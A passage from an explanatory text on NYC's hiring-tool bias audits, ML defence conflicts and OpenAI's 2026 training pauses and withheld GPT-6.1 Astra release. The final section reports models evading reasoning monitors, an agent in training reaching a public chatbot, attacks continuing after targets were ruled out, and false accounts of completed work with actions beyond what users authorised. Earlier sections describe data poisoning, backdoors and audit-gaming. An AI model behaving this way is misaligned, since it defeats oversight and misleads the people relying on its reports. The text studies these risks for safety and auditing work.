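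Suppose the bank from the earlier examples hires cashiers in Manhattan using a software score and an interview. The bank needs an audit if the score counts for 60% of the decision, but not if the score and the interview count for 50% each and the bank never uses the score to overrule the interviewers' conclusions. The tool and its effect on applicants could be almost the same in both cases.

The law covers early screening as well as the final choice. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it doesn't cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job.

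### Auditors, publication and penalties

The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The department keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool, and several employers may share that audit if each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. But each employer remains responsible for making sure the audit took place.

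Audits normally use historical data, which are records of how the tool treated real applicants. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has set no standard for statistical significance or for test data. It forbids auditors to guess applicants' sex or race, for example with software, so auditors leave people who didn't give this information out of the calculation and report only how many there were.

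Before using the tool, the employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, their selection rates and the resulting ratios. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the department's rule doesn't oblige the employer to offer one.

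The penalty for using an unaudited hiring tool is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so thirty days could cost up to $44,000. New York City's penalty schedule sets the usual amounts at $375 for a first violation and $1,350 for a second.

None of these penalties depends on the audit's result. The department's guidance confirms that the law requires no specific action if an audit seems to show that a tool disadvantages a group. The bank could publish a bad result and go on using the tool the same day, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. Local Law 144 is therefore a gate that requires paperwork but sets no pass condition for the tool's behaviour.

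### The impact ratio

The number at the centre of the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose the bank's tool selects 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 24 of 80 from another. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. That falls short of the four-fifths guideline long used in US employment practice, under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

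The sample is too small to be sure, however. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty of such a ratio on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error here is

√(1/24 − 1/80 + 1/40 − 1/100) ≈ 0.21

This gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.50 to 1.13. The second group's chance of selection might be anywhere from half the first group's to slightly higher than it, so the bank can't tell from these data whether the tool selects the groups at different rates. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would shrink to between 0.66 and 0.85. The bank could then be fairly confident that the rates differ, but not that the true ratio is below 0.80. It would need about 7,300 applicants in total to be confident of that.

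A strict limit of 0.80 would also stop many fair tools. If a tool selected 35% of each group in the long run, samples of 100 and 80 people would give a ratio below 0.80 roughly a quarter of the time by chance. The law doesn't require employers to publish a confidence interval, so someone reading a ratio of 0.75 has to work out from the group sizes how uncertain it is.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

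### Small groups

The audit must also cover combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, because a tool could treat women and Black applicants fairly on average and still disadvantage Black women. But each combination contains fewer people, so a single selection can change the ratio more. In one sample table in the department's rule, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

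Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still publish its size and selection rate and justify the omission. The 17 women make up about 0.7% of the 2,571 people in that table and are the only group with a ratio below four-fifths. An auditor could therefore lawfully omit their ratio and publish a table with none below four-fifths.

The 2% rule doesn't reliably remove groups that are too small to measure, either. The other sample table covers 168 people, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor has to include them. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, and every other group's ratio depends on that rate. In the larger table, an auditor could leave out a group of 51 under the same rule. A minimum number of people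 would make more sense than a minimum percentage.

### What happens before and after the tool

Because the law covers only people who have applied, the impact ratio can miss bias in how they came to apply. Suppose one program searches a résumé bank of 500 men and 500 women and invites 100 of the men and 20 of the women to apply. All of them do, and a second program selects 40% of each sex, or 40 men and 8 women. The published impact ratio is 1.00, but it would be 0.20 if measured from the original résumé bank.

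An audit that compares how many people in each group score above the median can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. If two groups of 100 applicants each have 50 people above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight come from the first group and two from the second, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. An audit at the employer's actual cut-off would find this disparity.

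The required categories also leave out age and disability. Federal law protects both, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains. A tool can discriminate by age without being given anyone's age, because it may learn to favour recent graduation years if the company's past employees were young.

### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. It doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong about them, so it doesn't show whether the tool rejected good candidates from one group more often than from another. That is hard to measure because employers rarely find out how rejected candidates would have done in the job.

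Even with perfect information, a tool usually can't equalise both. In the invented example below, half of group A is qualified, but only a fifth of group B is. The last two columns show two ways of treating group B.

| | Group A | Group B, same error rates as A | Group B, same selection rate as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 20 (100%) |
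| Unqualified but selected | 5 (10%) | 8 (10%) | 25 (31%) |
| Total selected | 45 | 24 | 45 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The reason is simple algebra. If a tool selects a share t of qualified applicants and a share f of unqualified ones, and a share b of the group is qualified, its selection rate is

t × b + f × (1 − b)

When t and f are the same for both groups, the groups' selection rates differ by (t − f) times the difference in b. Here the difference in selection rates is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or 21 people in every hundred. It disappears only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or if t equals f, in which case the tool can't distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

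A low impact ratio can still be a problem, because the labels for who is "qualified" usually come from earlier hiring decisions or managers' ratings. If those were biased, the difference between the groups may be partly or wholly false. An auditor who sees only a ratio of 0.53 can't tell how much of the difference is real. To find out, a company has to examine the labels, for example by checking whether the ratings match how much work people did.

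### Few audits and weak enforcement

Soon after enforcement began in July 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices to applicants from 13. Outsiders couldn't tell how many of the other 373 employers were breaking the law by not publishing an audit, because some may have used no automated hiring tool and others may have decided that theirs didn't "substantially assist" a decision.

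Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives another explanation from the study, which is that many tools may fall below the four-fifths threshold, and an employer that publishes such a result gives applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it that breaking Local Law 144 is the smaller risk. If so, the published audits overrepresent tools with favourable results, and their average is a poor guide to hiring tools in general. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 public audits known by November 2024 and found that even these were hard to locate and use.

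The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025. The department relied mostly on complaints. Auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. A low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers are complying.

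The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set, involving matters such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. Nobody has established how many of these would have led to a fine. All 32 companies had published something, so the review did not cover employers that had published nothing.

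Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. It declined to investigate all the potential violations, find out why complaints were so rare, or set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which isn't very reassuring given how it had been looking for evidence.

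### What changed in 2026

The department has since gained resources. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450. In September, Commissioner Sam Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The earlier reviews of audits seem to have lacked these skills.

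Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on 1 October the department and two other city agencies said a company can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm. Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 may follow, but the department's biggest settlement of the year, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but doesn't change the audit requirement or add a threshold.

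A December 2025 change in state law may matter more. New York amended its Human Rights Law to say expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that this largely confirms what the state's courts already accepted. An employer whose tool has such an effect must show that the tool is related to the job and necessary to the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would do. But an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects, so applicants in New York now depend more on state and city law.

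### Poisoned data that accuracy does not reveal

A bias audit can also help a security team. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), issued by the Justice Department and other federal agencies, warned that hiring tools can become biased through unrepresentative data, past discrimination or plain errors. An attacker can deliberately cause the same kind of skew by poisoning the training data, and this may barely change the tool's overall accuracy in tests.

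Suppose 900 applicants belong to group A and 100 to group B. The tool assesses 90% of each group correctly and selects 40% of each. Someone then poisons the training data so that the next version wrongly rejects 30 more people from group B. Accuracy for group B falls to 60%, but overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 87%, which still passes a release gate that requires 85%. The tool now selects 10 people from group B instead of 40, so the impact ratio drops from 1.00 to 0.25.

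Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) tested an attack of this kind in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*. They used a gradient-based method to craft training examples that would make a classifier treat two groups differently, and added them to synthetic data and to real records of criminal defendants. The attack increased the disparity both when the attacker knew the model completely and when the attacker designed the examples against a substitute model. The experiment didn't involve hiring, and it doesn't show how easily an outsider could get such examples into an employer's records.

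An audit can find a low ratio but can't identify the cause. Poisoning, biased managers and a change in who applies can all produce the same number, so the team has to compare the training data with an earlier trusted copy. The audit also misses attacks that don't follow its categories. The ratios would barely change if a backdoor promoted any résumé containing a rare phrase, or if poisoning targeted graduates of one college.

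Because audits are annual, a tool poisoned the day after its audit could reject people for a year before anyone calculated a new ratio. The law ties the audit to the tool rather than to a particular file, and employers don't have to publish a version number or a hash. A company that retrains its tool every month would do better to calculate the ratios for each new version before release, which takes almost no time once the data are in place.

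### Tools that behave differently when audited

Some systems behave well only when they are being tested. Volkswagen's diesel software, for example, recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. A hiring tool could do something similar if the auditor's applications looked different from real ones, for instance because they all arrived at once or followed a template. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a model may treat artificial résumés differently from the ones it was trained on.

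New York's preference for historical data protects well against a tool that behaves differently during an audit, because the data come from decisions the tool made about real people before the audit began. Test data offer much less protection, and the department has set no requirements for them. An auditor who has to use test data could mix the test applications with real ones and check that the version being tested has the same hash as the one in use.

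Historical data have a different weakness. The employer or vendor supplies them and could leave out a bad month or a department with poor results. Under the city's guidance, employers may limit the data to a region or period, though the audit should explain why. A signed chain of daily records, like the chain of training records in Atlas, would let an auditor check whether any days were missing, but not whether the decisions were recorded accurately.

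### The case for publishing without a threshold

Defenders of the law can point out that almost everything known about its failures comes from published audits. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential violations only because 32 companies had put their results online, and the analysis of 116 audits also depended on publication. Publication also puts pressure on vendors, since an employer can compare two tools' ratios and may not want its name beside the worse one.

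Published ratios can also help people who believe a tool rejected them unfairly. Local Law 144 doesn't limit their right to sue, and under the amended state law they don't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. A ratio gives a lawyer or the city's Commission on Human Rights a reason to demand the underlying data, though it isn't proof by itself. An employer that has published a low ratio can't easily claim that it didn't know about the disparity.

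There is also a reasonable argument against a legal threshold, since an employer under pressure to reach 0.80 might adjust scores until the ratio met it, without considering whether the tool chose suitable people. With small samples, an employer might pass or fail by chance.

The pressure works only on employers that publish their ratios, and employers have a reason not to publish because the ratios can be used as evidence against them. More fines for missing audits would probably help more than a threshold, because an employer can avoid a threshold the same way it avoids the audit. In the meantime, any employer can set its own rule. The bank could investigate whenever a ratio falls below 0.80, and stop using the tool if the whole 95% interval is below 1 and it can't show that the difference reflects the needs of the job. If the tool selected 40 of 100 candidates from one group and 24 of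 80 from the other, the ratio would be 0.75 but the interval would include 1, so the bank would investigate and keep using the tool while it gathered more data.

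## Combining defences in one pipeline

A bank that audits its hiring tool for bias will probably also want the tool to resist poisoned records and keep applicants' data private. Each aim has its own defences, and researchers usually test a defence alone, even though defences with different aims can weaken each other. The pedestrian team combined four defences, which lowered performance on clean images by 1.5 points, but all four had the same aim of keeping detection accurate under attack.

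### The Landseer experiments

*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs defences together and measures how each affects the others. The researchers started with 35 published defences. Eleven had no public code, four worked on tables of data instead of images, and six had errors the researchers couldn't fix. They built 11 of the remaining 14 (40% of the original set) into Landseer.

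Each defence acts before training, during training, after training or at deployment.

| Risk | Defences and their stages | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Adversarial training (during); a program that cleans up images (after) | Robust accuracy |
| Poisoning | Outlier filter (before); pruning, which removes parts of the network (after) | AUROC of the filter; success rate of the backdoor |
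| Leaks about training records | Differential privacy (during or at deployment) | Success of a membership inference attack; privacy budget |
| Model theft | Watermark (before); fingerprint (at deployment) | Share of watermarks recognised; confidence of the match |
| Unequal treatment | Fairness method (during) | Difference in selection rates |
| Unexplained decisions | Explanations (at deployment) | Error of the explanations |

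A watermark of this kind is a backdoor that the owner plants. The model gives a chosen answer to images with a secret mark, so the owner can later recognise a stolen copy. A fingerprint serves the same purpose but uses characteristics the model already has.

Sharma and colleagues tested more than 700 combinations of defences on CIFAR-10 photographs with a small network, ResNet-20. To find the cause of a change, they compared each combination with versions that lacked one of its defences, and looked for the smallest combination that showed the change. They ignored changes below 2%, called those between 2% and 5% moderate, and called larger ones severe. They report these categories instead of raw scores.

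Earlier researchers had studied 15 pairs of defences, and eight of the pairs conflicted. The table shows some of these 15 pairs along with new ones.

| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, then pruning against backdoors | Conflict |
| Watermark, then adversarial training | Conflict |
| Adversarial training, then differential privacy at deployment | Conflict |
| Differentially private training, then pruning against backdoors | No conflict |
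| Outlier filter and watermark, both before training | No significant change |
| Outlier filter, then adversarial training | Both measures improved by more than 5% |
| Adversarial training, then the image cleaner | Robust accuracy improved by more than 5% |

The stage at which a defence is applied affects how well it combines with others. Adversarial training conflicted with a poisoning defence applied after training but worked well with one applied before training. Defences that act before or during training affected other defences in more than 95% of their combinations, though some of those effects were improvements.

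A few of the results need checking. Adding a fingerprint or explanations to one set of five defences raised robust accuracy by more than 5%, although neither changes the model. Random variation between runs could explain this, in which case 5% is too low a threshold for some measures. The gain from the image cleaner is also uncertain until someone tests the combination with an adaptive attack, because earlier cleaners such as PixelDefend looked strong until researchers tested them that way. Sharma and colleagues also assume that combining defences creates no new kinds of attack.

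### Adversarial training and membership inference

If a model's training data came from a hospital, a successful membership inference attack reveals that someone was a patient there.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences against adversarial examples and found that all of them made it easier for an attacker to tell whether a record was in the training data. Because adversarial training uses altered copies of the training records, each record has more influence on the model, and the model's behaviour differs more between training records and new ones.

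The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2017 classifies 99% of its training images correctly but only 87% of the test images, while a normally trained version scores 100% and 95%. The larger gap makes it easier to tell which images were used in training. An attacker with equal numbers of training and test images could guess "training" whenever the model classifies an image correctly and "test" otherwise. These guesses would be right for (99 + 13) ÷ 2 = 56% of the images with the adversarially trained network and (100 + 5) ÷ 2 = 52.5% with the normal one, compared with 50% for random guessing.

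Song and colleagues measure an attack by its advantage, which is twice the difference between its accuracy and 50%. In this example the advantage is 12 points for the adversarially trained network and 5 for the normal one. Better attacks use the model's confidence and its outputs for altered images. Their advantage against defended models was up to 4.5 times as large as against undefended ones on a set of faces, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and twice on pictures of clothing.

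*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) proves that in a simple setting adversarial training can raise or lower the risk of membership inference, depending on the perturbation budget and the size of the training set. A team that uses adversarial training should therefore measure this risk on its own model.

### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. For every possible result of training,

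P(result with the record) ≤ e^b × P(result without the record) + δ

Here b is the privacy budget and δ is a very small allowance. Most papers write the privacy budget as ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget. With a privacy budget of 1, including a record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance.

The usual method for differentially private training computes how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, explain why this hurts small groups more. A model tends to be worse at unusual examples, so those examples produce larger changes, which the method shrinks more. If the limit is 1, the method cuts a change of size 5 to a fifth of its size. The noise also hides the combined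 effect of five similar examples much more easily than that of 500. In one of their experiments, a model that classified faces by gender was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap.

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a similar experiment in which private training reduced accuracy by 7.07 percentage points for the well-represented classes and by 68.07 points for the under-represented class. But on two other datasets, Adult and Dutch, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy, so group size alone doesn't predict the loss.

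The same groups may also get less privacy. In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022), the average privacy budget was 44.2% higher for cat images, which the model classified worst, than for car images, which it classified best. A different method, PATE, trains several models on separate parts of the data and has them vote, with added noise, on labels for a final model. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023) reports that PATE still affects groups unequally, but less so at similar levels of privacy.

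Sharma and colleagues found that differential privacy, which can protect against membership inference, conflicted with adversarial training whichever was applied first. Little can be concluded about strong privacy from their experiments, however, because they set the privacy budget at 50. That budget lets a single training record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is practically no guarantee. The wider evidence is mixed. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which private training could leave models open to adversarial examples, and a 2023 study in which private models could also be robust.

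### Memorisation as a common cause

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed research on how defences affect risks they weren't meant to address. They suggest that most of these side effects come from overfitting and memorisation. A model has memorised a record if it would probably get that record wrong without having trained on it:

memorisation = P(correct, trained with the record) − P(correct, trained without it)

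A model often has to memorise unusual records to classify them correctly, because it has few similar examples to learn from. Differential privacy reduces memorisation, which protects those records but lowers accuracy on them. Adversarial training tends to increase memorisation and makes some records easier to recognise as training data.

| Defence | Risks it can increase |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Membership inference, reconstruction of training data, differences between groups |
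| Outlier removal | Membership inference, inference of sensitive attributes, differences between groups |
| Differential privacy | Adversarial examples, differences between groups |
| Fairness training | Adversarial examples, poisoning, membership inference |
| Explanations | Adversarial examples, model theft, membership inference |

If the bank removes outliers during data screening to pass its poisoning gate, it could worsen its results at the privacy gate and in the bias audit. When a developer removes the records that a model has memorised and retrains the model, it memorises other records, which then become more exposed. A filter may also flag too many records from minorities because those records are rare.

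The survey's pattern has exceptions, and applying it takes judgement when two causes have opposite effects. But Duddu and colleagues used it to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments confirmed both.

### Why order matters

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, explain that a later defence can spoil an earlier one either by overwriting the earlier one's changes or by removing a weakness that it depends on.

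Watermarks show the second problem. Duddu and colleagues planted one in a model that classified pictures of clothing, and the model gave the owner's chosen answer to 99.91% of the marked images. They then fine-tuned the last layers on clean data to remove backdoors, and the figure fell to 10.18%, about the same as for a model that never had a watermark. Both gates measure how often the model gives the planted answer, so the drop that satisfies the backdoor gate also makes the model fail the watermark gate.

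A different watermark, added after the fine-tuning, avoided the conflict. It changes a small fraction of the model's answers to users, so that any copy trained on those answers also carries the mark. The owner could recognise the mark in every test on the clothing pictures, while the backdoor's success rate stayed at about 10%.

The order of defences can also matter within a stage. Sharma and colleagues found that the order of the outlier filter and the watermark made no difference when they used only those two. When they added adversarial training, the watermark survived much better if the filter came first. A likely explanation is that a filter applied second removes some watermarked images as outliers, leaving enough for the watermark to survive ordinary training, but adversarial training weakens it further. The watermark covered 10% of the images and the filter was set to treat 10% as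 outliers, so in the worst case the filter could have removed every watermarked image.

### Changing a model after its tests

Teams often change a model after it has passed its tests. They compress it to run on cheaper hardware, fine-tune it for a customer, or merge its weights with another model's. The earlier test results may not apply to the changed model, just as they may not apply after retraining.

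Duddu and colleagues pruned adversarially trained models to remove backdoors and measured the effect. Pruning is also a common way to compress models. They tested robust accuracy with several versions of AutoAttack and kept the lowest result. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs. The second dataset consists of faces, which the model classifies as under 30 or older.

| Model | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, under attack | Faces, no attack | Faces, under attack |
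|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90.97 | 7.96 | 80.28 | 0.00 |
| Adversarially trained | 86.93 | 76.59 | 73.38 | 37.38 |
| Adversarially trained, then pruned | 90.39 | 46.00 | 80.28 | 0.00 |

Pruning lowered the clothing model's robust accuracy by 30.59 points and reduced the face model's to zero. Changing the settings of both defences didn't solve the problem. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the parts of the network that store backdoors overlap with those that provide robustness.

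However, the size of the drop is uncertain. Pruning normally lowers accuracy on unaltered images, as it did when used alone, but here that accuracy rose to about the level of the undefended models. The pruned models may therefore have differed from the adversarially trained ones in some way besides pruning. A method that prunes only to save memory would also remove different parts of the network, and could do either more damage or less.

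Suppose a release policy for the clothing model requires at least 90% accuracy on unaltered images and at least 70% under attack (invented thresholds). After adversarial training, the team tests only accuracy under attack and records 76.59%. It then prunes the model, tests only accuracy on unaltered images and records 90.39%. Both gates have passed, but neither version of the model meets both thresholds. The adversarially trained version has 86.93% accuracy on unaltered images, and the pruned version has 46.00% under attack.

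To prevent this, a team can require every result in a release decision to carry the hash of the shipped file. It should also run the tests with any input filters and output changes in place, because these affect what users get. Earlier tests are still useful for catching problems with little effort, but they work better as advisory gates. Compressed copies that volunteers upload to Hugging Face also need their own tests, even if the original model passed.

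Differential privacy is a partial exception, because its guarantee survives any later change that doesn't use the private data again. The bank could prune a privately trained model without weakening the guarantee, but fine-tuning the model on the same customers' records without differential privacy would break it. Either change could still affect the model's accuracy for different groups, so the bank would have to repeat the bias audit.

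### Predicting which defences are compatible

Testing every combination takes a lot of computation, and many combinations work. Duddu and colleagues propose Def\Con, a method that predicts conflicts without training any models. For two defences at the same stage, it predicts a conflict if the second changes the whole model or dataset. For defences at different stages, it predicts a conflict only if the first, such as a backdoor watermark, depends on a weakness that the second removes.

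The researchers tested Def\Con on 30 pairs of defences that nobody had studied before, and it was right about 27. A simpler rule, which allows any two defences that act at different stages, was right about 18. Most of the pairs were compatible, so the researchers also averaged the accuracy for compatible and conflicting pairs, which gave 81% for Def\Con and 36% for the simpler rule. Adjusting the settings resolved one of the three conflicts that Def\Con had missed and raised its average to 86%.

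Some combinations of three defences also worked. When Duddu and colleagues combined adversarial training, explanations and the watermark in the model's answers, the clothing model kept a robust accuracy of 79.37%, and the owner could always recognise the watermark. But the error of the explanations was 0.96, compared with 0.12 for explanations alone, and a model with that error might not pass a strict gate.

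The method's five predictions of conflict were correct, but three of the 25 pairs it called compatible conflicted, including adversarial training with pruning. Wrongly calling a pair compatible is the more dangerous kind of mistake. Sharma and colleagues contradict three more of the method's predictions. They found that fingerprinting conflicted with both adversarial training and differentially private training, and that explanations conflicted with adversarial training. They used different data and a different explanation tool, so both groups could be right about their own set-ups.

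A team can therefore use Def\Con to rule out bad combinations before it spends money on training, but it shouldn't skip the final tests because of a favourable prediction. Five defences form ten pairs. If all ten are predicted to be compatible, each has a 12% chance of conflicting, as in the first test, and the pairs are independent, the chance that none of them conflict is about 28%.

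## Stopping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Final tests protect users only if a company is willing to hold back a model that fails. OpenAI faced this decision several times between July and September 2026. It paused parts of its training, released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions, and cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development.

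Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as overall risk doesn't rise.

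These rules focused on release, but the July break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing. OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical, so the rule requiring safeguards during development didn't apply. The company concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in.

### The pauses in training

Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the first four pauses in the table. The fifth followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account, says that pause lasted 11 days.

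| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Research models running code or using internet tools, July | The Hugging Face break-in | New controls, with a separate review of each workload |
| RL on models meant for release, for two weeks | The break-in and early evidence about Astra's abilities | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned RL run, until 28 August | The same | New safety and security requirements |
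| Astra work below the new security standard, August | Possible Critical capability | Moving each workload to a more secure environment |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models, September | The agent's contact with the chatbot | Additional safeguards |

OpenAI described its new requirements but published no score that a run had to reach. It also presented the pauses as company decisions, without naming the person or committee that made them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the largest run met a standard set in advance or whether OpenAI judged by late August that it had done enough.

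Under its monitoring rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system noticing a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alert was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. On 20 September the alert came after 15 minutes but the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the rule covered this alert, staff should have stopped the run within about 45 minutes of the incident.

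OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. The control doesn't shorten the time people take to give the order, so OpenAI's September training guidelines, summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, recommend an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The run could still continue for hours if someone acknowledges the alert and then hesitates.

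### Releasing a model at the Critical level

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In work led by experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

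The Critical designation left the release up to OpenAI, which had to decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company has no numerical threshold for that. It decided that the safeguards did and released Astra on 3 September, but at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

The table compares Astra with Sol in two of OpenAI's tests and one by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), as reported in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

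| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks (OpenAI) | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to get at surrounding security systems instead of solving its task (OpenAI) | 56% | 0% |
| Completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in a simulation (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks much safer than Sol in OpenAI's tests and much more dangerous in AISI's. This may be partly because AISI counted completed attacks, so a more skilful model would score worse even if it attempted no more of them. AISI also ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. But OpenAI also ran its second test without cyber safeguards, and it designed that test around the Hugging Face break-in. A model can learn to avoid one known kind of misbehaviour and still misbehave in an unfamiliar setting. In some of AISI's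 tests, Astra continued to attack targets after the instructions had explicitly ruled them out.

OpenAI also disclosed a problem with monitoring, which is meant to catch what alignment training misses. Its monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Most of that difference may be a real improvement, but some of it could arise because Astra reveals less in its reasoning.

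### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the details in an interview with the Wall Street Journal.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without asking them first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. This persistence may be connected to the unauthorised actions, because a model that learns to work around obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Jain said it was hard to find the right balance.

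Jain told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but neither the bar nor the scores are public. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations, which the Journal's report didn't name. If the bar was the predecessor's score, it only prevents a new version from being worse than the last, so a successor that attacked simulated targets as often as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's tests could pass.

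OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and train the same base model further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) briefly lists GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

### What a safety case adds to a list of passed tests

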